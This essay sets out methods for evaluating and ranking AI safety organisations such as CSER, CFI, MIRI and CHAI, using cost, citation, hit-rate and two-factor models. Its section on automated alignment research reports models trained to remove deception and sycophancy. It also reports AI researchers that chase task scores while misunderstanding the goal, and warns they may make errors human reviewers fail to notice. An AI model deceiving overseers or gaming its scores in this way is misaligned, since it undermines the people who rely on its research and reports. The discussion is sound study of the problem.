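A respected name can give a weak report more influence than its arguments deserve. If a minister acts on a poor report from Cambridge and later regrets it, she may be less willing to listen to the next centre, even if its work is good. NunoSempere considered this danger, known as "poisoning the well", for the parliamentary group on future generations that CSER's researchers had set up, and thought it unlikely. He was more worried that the group's existence might stop someone from founding a better one, though he judged its work worth that risk. Nobody seems to have documented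 either harm in CSER's case, but any range of estimates for the value of its reputation should still extend below zero.

Influence can also deepen quarrels between research communities. yomoyomo, who is sceptical of predictions of doom, links MIRI's book to an older dispute with AI ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Rumman Chowdhury. Chowdhury complains that many people who warn of extinction have never suffered from structural inequality, and so skip past the harms that AI does now. If the book makes researchers like these less willing to work with people in AI safety, it undoes some of CFI's work to bring the two sides together.

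People in AI safety also disagree about tone. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a moderate camp that wants to stay on good terms with universities, companies and governments, and contrasts it with MIRI, which thinks the public is tired of careful messages. Each camp believes that saying what it honestly thinks is also better publicity. Yudkowsky accepted in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) that the book might put some people off, but he thought someone had to say it.

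This dispute is unusually easy to test. A researcher could randomly assign people to read a blunt passage, a moderate one or neither, then ask them all a month later what they think of AI regulation and its advocates. The result wouldn't settle how senators react, but it would be better evidence than either camp's intuitions.

The most serious accusation is that early warnings about AI helped inspire the companies now building it. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in very capable AI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The accusation also extends to Cambridge, because Tallinn, who co-founded CSER there, was an early investor in DeepMind and later led a funding round for Anthropic.

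Altman was teasing a critic, so his remark should carry somewhat less weight. But he helped make the decision he was describing, so he is a better witness than an unnamed member of Congress whose praise MIRI reports. An evaluator who accepts that praise should take the accusation at least as seriously.

The warnings matter to the extent that they made these companies appear sooner or behave differently. Google was already spending heavily on machine learning before OpenAI began in 2015, so somebody would probably have built large AI systems anyway. Some founders also hired safety researchers because they took the warnings seriously. The net effect could be a large harm or a modest benefit, and the public evidence doesn't settle which. An average over MIRI's whole history should include this effect, but a donor considering the next grant can mostly ignore it, since those companies now exist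 whatever MIRI does.

### Counting one effect several times

An evaluator who counts reputation separately can easily credit the same work several times. For example, CSER's 2018 report on malicious uses of AI appears in a list of publications, supports claims of policy influence in Cambridge's submission to the national research assessment, and could also serve as evidence of CSER's standing.

Suppose a report lowers risk by 10 units, entirely because a minister adopts its main proposal. The evaluator gives it 2 units for being well cited, 10 for the policy success and 3 for improving the centre's reputation. The total is 15, although risk fell by only 10. The report had value only because the minister used it, so the 10 units already include the 2. The 3 units may prove real if the minister trusts the centre's next report more, but the evaluator will then count them as a policy success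 in a later year.

The remedy is to record each effect once, at the furthest point in the chain supported by evidence. Here that is the minister's decision, and the citations count as evidence for it but add no extra points. Reputation gets credit only for effects not recorded elsewhere, such as a stranger's decision to enter the field.

Effects on people can also be counted twice. If CFI trains a student who then writes five papers at CHAI, an evaluator who adds her QARYs at CFI to her papers at CHAI has double-counted her work. The Center for AI Safety's *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters* invites readers of MIRI's book to sign up for the Center's newsletter. Someone who reads the book, subscribes and later changes career could appear as a success in both organisations' reports. A total for the field should count that person once and divide the credit between the two organisations,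 perhaps by Shapley value.

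## Combining the measures into a comparison

Papers, expert opinions, policy changes and trained researchers are measured in different units, so an evaluator who wants to rank CSER, CFI, MIRI and CHAI has to combine them. The evaluator can convert everything into a common unit, such as the reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe, or score each organisation on several scales and add up the weighted scores. The evaluator can also publish a *profile*, which reports each dimension separately and lets readers weigh them.

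### What a single number requires

In his 2021 evaluations, NunoSempere wanted to see how useful numerical estimates would be for longtermist organisations. His model was GiveWell, which estimates how much its recommended charities spend to save a life. He did not arrive at comparable figures, which he said would have required resolving and quantifying the remaining uncertainties about each organisation, then converting each organisation's impact to a common unit.

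The only question he listed for CSER was how much of its work was of high value from a longtermist perspective. Even an exact answer would not have given him a common unit, because he would also have needed to know how many decisions that work changed and how much each decision lowered the risk. He would have needed similar figures about training methods for CHAI and about public opinion for MIRI.

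NunoSempere came closest to such a comparison in the case of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. ALLFED already had a model comparing its work with AI safety in a common unit, and it gave about 95% confidence that extra money would do more good at ALLFED. With NunoSempere's own inputs, the figure was about 50%. For a much larger sum, around $100 million, his inputs lowered the figure from about 60% to 15%, though he didn't fully believe the 15%.

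Errors also build up along the chain. Suppose an organisation's effect is the product of three independent estimates, and the 95% range for each runs from a third of the best guess to three times it. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the range for the product runs from the best guess divided by *k* to the best guess times *k*, where

k = 3^√3 ≈ 6.7

The top of that range is about 45 times the bottom. If two organisations both have this much uncertainty and the best guess for one is twice that for the other, there is about a 31% chance that the lower-rated one is better.

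A single number is still worth attempting, because the evaluator has to write down assumptions that others can then challenge. The number should always appear with its range.

### Weighted scores

A weighted score avoids the common unit. If x(k) is an organisation's score on dimension k and w(k) is the weight of that dimension, then

total = sum of w(k) × x(k)

The evaluator has to put papers and policy changes on the same scale before adding them. A common method is to divide each figure by the highest on that measure, so the leader scores 1. This can make the ranking of two organisations depend on whether a third is included. In an invented example with equal weights, A has 10 good papers and 4 policy changes, and B has 6 papers and 7 policy changes. B ranks above A until the evaluator adds C, which has no papers and 14 policy changes, and then A ranks above B.

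| | Papers | Policy successes | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| C | 0 | 14 | | 0.50 |

If scores depend on which organisations are being compared, adding one can change the order of the others. For example, B may be just ahead of A until C is added. C comes last, but A is now ahead of B, although neither has changed. Fixed scales prevent this. The evaluator could decide in advance, for instance, that 20 good papers earn full marks.

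Adding scores also lets a strength on one dimension make up for a complete failure on another. That is wrong if the work has no effect unless every dimension succeeds, as with a report's quality and its readership. Multiplying the scores, or taking their geometric mean, gives zero whenever one of them is zero. But this would be too harsh where the dimensions are separate routes to safety, since CHAI can be useful without writing laws.

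### Keeping the dimensions apart

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies overall and in six categories, so a reader who cares only about governance can look at that grade alone. In the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

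Mistral, a French company that releases models for others to download and modify, came last. It said that the framework didn't suit its way of developing AI. It also hadn't answered the institute's survey, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of its low grade came from bad practice and how much from missing information. CSER could similarly object that a score based mostly on machine-learning papers doesn't suit its work, and an evaluator who gave zero for every missing figure would mark it down for its accounting.

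A profile avoids both problems because it can leave blanks unfilled. If one organisation is at least as good as another on every dimension, the profile is enough for a decision, since no choice of positive weights can reverse the order. Otherwise a donor still has to choose weights, but can see the trade-offs when choosing them. I think a profile is the best of the three options for these organisations, and a combined figure should be added only for a named reader whose priorities are clear.

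### Why the ranking depends on the state of the field

Even a reader with clear priorities can't fix the weights for good, because the value of each kind of work depends on what others have already done. Let *s* be the chance that a workable safety method exists in time, and *a* the chance that developers adopt it if it does. In the simplest model,

chance of a good outcome = s × a

Technical safety work mainly raises *s*, and governance work mainly raises *a*. The table shows how much adding 0.05 to either factor raises the chance of a good outcome in two possible states of the field.

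| State of the field | Starting chance | Gain from adding 0.05 to s | Gain from adding 0.05 to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.2, a = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| s = 0.6, a = 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.010 | 0.030 |

The technical work is worth 2.5 times as much as the governance work in the first state, but only a third as much in the second. Each factor multiplies any gain in the other, so if both are equally easy to raise, raising the lower one helps more. CHAI could therefore rank above CSER one year and below it five years later, even if the staff and the quality of their work stayed the same.

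The model's two factors aren't really separate, since a cheaper method is easier to adopt and a law requiring safety may also fund research. A developer may also adopt a method that seems to work but doesn't, which could be worse than having no method if the developer then feels confident enough to release a dangerous system. Finally, raising one factor by 0.05 may cost far more than raising the other by the same amount.

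It also has no place for MIRI's campaign to halt superintelligence. If *h* is the chance of a lasting halt, and a halt counts as a good outcome, the formula becomes

chance of a good outcome = h + (1 − h) × s × a

Someone who thinks, as MIRI's leaders seem to, that a technical solution is very unlikely to arrive in time might set *s* at 0.02, *a* at 0.5 and *h* near zero. Adding 0.05 to *a* then gains only 0.001, while adding it to *h* gains about 0.05. For that person, ordinary governance work that helps companies adopt safety methods is almost worthless, but a campaign for a halt could be worth a lot even if it would probably fail. The label "governance" is too broad for the model because it covers both kinds of work.

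### Evidence from automated alignment research

AI systems that do safety research could raise *s* quickly. The best recent evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

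For each fault, five copies of the model worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the small model and then received scores on three to five safety tests. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any of the test scores got zero overall. They kept a further test hidden. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the score on the hidden test.

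They also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The automated search beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five copies for that long at about $4 an hour each costs roughly $128 in model use, not counting the training hardware. A researcher paid $150 an hour for eight hours costs $1,200. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had only one attempt each, while the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150.

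Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Opus 4.8. The trained model reached 65% on their alignment measure, compared with 72% for the released model. Two of the three worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and the company benefits if people believe that AI can do this work. Still, the results agree with those of an earlier system, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which also came from Anthropic's programme and reduced similar faults with little human help.

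All these faults are easy to measure, but the most worrying ones may not be. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that much alignment research has no clear test of success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. No one can safely release a possibly dangerous system to see what it does, so researchers must rely on indirect evidence. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems trained on human approval to do research to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Many AI-written studies could also share the same error, so someone who treated them as independent would be far too confident.

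There are early signs of this problem. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three sets of experiments at Arcadia Impact in which models often misunderstood the point of a task while pursuing its score, and researchers reading the long logs formed wrong impressions. Anthropic researchers think the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects experiments to be easier to automate than the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it.

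The evidence on adoption is mixed. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports the AI Safety Index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments. The institute behind the index campaigns for stricter control of AI, though it didn't set the grades itself. Later that year, according to *AI #197*, OpenAI announced that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company), and Anthropic took further steps on its own.

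None of this measures *a* directly. A company may adopt a cheap training method but withdraw a promise to stop development, because only the promise could make it lose its lead. Even the automated methods have drawbacks. In the results Chen and colleagues report, instruction-following scores fell for all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The drops were within the statistical margin, so the methods passed, but a company selling an assistant might refuse to accept a loss of that size.

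*s* is probably rising fast for faults that researchers can already measure, and adoption is becoming the scarcer factor. This favours governance work and lowers the value of a technical group that only invents more fixes for known faults. *s* may still be very low for faults that nobody can yet measure, and the 2026 results provide little evidence about it. CHAI's theoretical work on what machines should aim for, or CFI's work on testing AI abilities, could become more valuable if it produces better targets for automated researchers.

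### Rare large successes

Even if an evaluator knew the right weights, an organisation's record could still mislead, because most of its value may come from very few outputs. In a 2016 essay on hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy called philanthropy a "hits business" and said it would fund projects that were more than 90% likely to fail. It regarded a grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths as no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

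One example in Open Philanthropy's essay is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farming research behind the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving over a billion lives. Open Philanthropy acknowledges in a footnote that its examples may suffer from survivorship bias, since the essay doesn't count similar projects that failed. It argues that it didn't draw these cases from a huge number of possibilities, because the donors were probably among the few most prominent philanthropists in their fields. But that is a guess about the number of donors, and each may have funded many failures.

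Suppose one output in twenty is worth 100 and each of the others is worth 1. The share of the total that comes from the one success is

100 / (100 + 19) ≈ 84%

Suppose each output has an independent 5% chance of being a hit worth 100 and is otherwise worth 1. The average output is then worth about 6, but an organisation with ten outputs has a 60% chance of having no hits and averaging only 1 per output. An equally good organisation with one hit in ten averages 10.9, so luck alone can make it look about eleven times as good.

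An evaluator would need about 435 outputs from each of two organisations to distinguish a 5% hit rate from a 10% hit rate by the usual statistical standards. Riedel and Deibel found fewer formal papers than that across all 17 organisations they studied. CSER and MIRI are therefore unlikely ever to produce enough papers for an evaluator to compare their hit rates this way.

Under its present name, Coefficient Giving, the funder puts more trust in track records. *Hits-Based Giving* reports that one of the funder's most consistent findings is that past performance predicts future results. The funder looks for people with excellent records of "execution or insight", even if their specific approach is unproven. This is consistent with the arithmetic. Ten papers can show that a group reasons carefully and finishes what it starts, which probably makes a hit more likely, but they can't show how often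 the group will produce hits.

The possibility of a hit can't excuse every disappointing record either, since any organisation can claim its big success is still on the way. Coefficient Giving suspects that its own models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. It also says it won't fund a project unless it is sure what success would look like. An evaluator could ask each organisation to name its possible hit, the route to it and an early sign of failure. Harm can also be rare but large, so the worst plausible case belongs in the same profile.

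### Choosing the time window

With so few hits, the choice of dates can decide the result. CHAI's paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and MIRI's on logical induction are among their organisations' best-known papers, and both came out in 2016. A five-year window that opens in 2017 instead of 2016 excludes them, while CSER loses no comparable paper and keeps its 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

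A long measurement window includes more successes, but at MIRI it would mix the results of several strategies. A window covering only the current strategy would start in 2023 and last about three years, which is too short for most effects on policy to appear.

It helps to use separate periods for the work and its effects. Britain's REF 2021, for example, accepted effects from 2013 to 2020 of research dating back to 2000. For a review of average yield, an evaluator in 2026 could count work from 2016 to 2022 and effects up to today. A donor deciding on the next grant should give more weight to recent work by people who are still at the centre or organisation, and accept that there will be little evidence. In either case, the evaluator should fix the dates before looking at the results, and also publish the ranking with the dates moved by a year or two.

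### A matched comparison

The evaluator should start by writing down the inclusion rule and the dates, before seeing any list of papers. Otherwise it is too easy to find reasons to exclude the work of an organisation they dislike.

The next step is to match each group with a similar one. A governance programme at CSER or CFI should be compared with one at a governance institute, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, and a technical group at Cambridge should be compared with CHAI. Each pair should also be similar in age and size if possible. An invented example shows how misleading an unmatched comparison can be.

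| | Broad-mandate centre | Alignment-focused organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | $4 million, 32 papers | $1 million, 10 papers |
| Governance papers per $1 million | 8 | 10 |
| Technical safety | $1 million, 3 papers | $4 million, 16 papers |
| Technical papers per $1 million | 3 | 4 |
| All papers per $1 million | 7 | 5.2 |

The broad-mandate centre produces more papers for its money overall, but fewer in each field. Its overall figure is higher only because it spends most of its money on governance, where papers cost less in this example. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Matching separates how well an organisation does its work from which work it chose, and the two-factor model is better for judging that choice.

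Matching ignores any benefit of having several subjects in one building. If a specialist on pandemics at CSER helps a colleague write a better paper on AI, the comparison will count the paper but not her time. The evaluator should ask about such help and add her time to the cost.

Third, evaluators should match each set of outputs with its costs, including a share of the overheads, from the same years or slightly earlier. Readers from several fields then judge a sample of work without authors' names, ideally by comparing pairs. They should read papers from both kinds of organisation in a mixed order, so that tiredness or growing strictness affects both equally. If there are too many papers to read, a random sample is better than each organisation's favourites, though reading the favourites separately may reveal an exceptional paper.

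After that, the evaluator reports effects on careers, reputation and the field as ranges, separately from the direct effects. Finally, the evaluator calculates which weights would reverse the result. "CHAI is ahead unless a policy paper is worth more than two technical papers" is more useful than "CHAI is ahead", because readers can decide whether they accept the condition.

### The four organisations

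Public evidence is not good enough to carry out the whole procedure. This table shows what is known and leaves a blank where there is no usable figure. The ranks for 2016 to 2020 are approximate and compare only the organisations that Riedel and Deibel tracked.

| | CSER | CFI | MIRI | CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest known yearly spending | $1.3 million (2021) | | $7.1 million (2025) | $1.25 million (2021) |
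| Amount spent on AI safety | | | | |
| AI safety items in Larks's 2021 review | 5 | | 4 | 12 |
| Citation rank in technical safety, 2016–2020 | | | 3rd | 2nd |
| Citation rank in governance and strategy, 2016–2020 | 3rd | 3rd | | |
| Blind reading of a sample | | | | |
| Best evidence of influence on decisions about AI | Statement that OpenAI delayed publication as a joint report advised | | Private remarks by members of Congress, reported by MIRI | |
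| Range for indirect effects | | | | |

Twenty of the 32 cells are empty, but a blank doesn't mean zero. CFI has certainly spent money and published papers since 2021, and CHAI may have influenced companies that keep their training methods secret.

The last step of the procedure can be done for one pair, CSER and CHAI, but only roughly. At the 2021 costs of $260,000 per listed item for CSER and about $104,000 for CHAI, a CSER item would have to be worth 2.5 CHAI items for the two to yield equal value per dollar. If the CSER figure is in pounds, that rises to about 3.5. But if relevant work took only 5/23 of CSER's budget, matching the share of its researchers whom NunoSempere judged aligned, each CSER item cost about $57,000 and would need to be worth only 0.54 of a CHAI item.

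The answer moves from 3.5 to 0.54 even when the assessment of every paper stays the same. These figures are too rough to show which centre was better value. The first gap to fill is how much CSER and CFI spend on AI each year, which the centres could disclose. That would narrow the range more than another count of papers.

### The objection that scoring distorts research

Researchers who know how an evaluator will score them may start working to raise their score. A centre could, for example, avoid a question that might take ten years to answer. Funders can change their behaviour too. Open Philanthropy worried that its staff would avoid a good grant because it was hard to justify in public, so it separated the decision from the public explanation.

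The Leiden Manifesto, which Diana Hicks, Paul Wouters and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, offers ten principles for using research statistics. It warns that indicators change the system they measure, and that relying on a single indicator invites gaming. Its example is Australia, which in the 1990s funded universities largely by the number of papers they published. Output rose, but mostly in less-cited journals. Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues disputed this account in 2017, arguing that the quality of Australian research had improved, so it is uncertain how much indicators distort research even in the best-known case.

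The Leiden Manifesto recommends using numbers to support expert judgement, not replace it, and letting the people being evaluated check the data. It also warns against false precision, which is a reason not to rank CSER and CHAI on a difference of a few papers. An evaluator can reduce gaming by using several measures, reading a random sample of papers, and reviewing each organisation about every five years instead of every year.

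The manifesto's advice to measure an institution's performance against its own mission is harder for a donor to follow, because CSER's mission includes pandemics and climate change. A donor who wants only to reduce AI risk can reasonably ignore that work, but should then publish the result as a judgement of CSER's AI programme, not of CSER as a whole.
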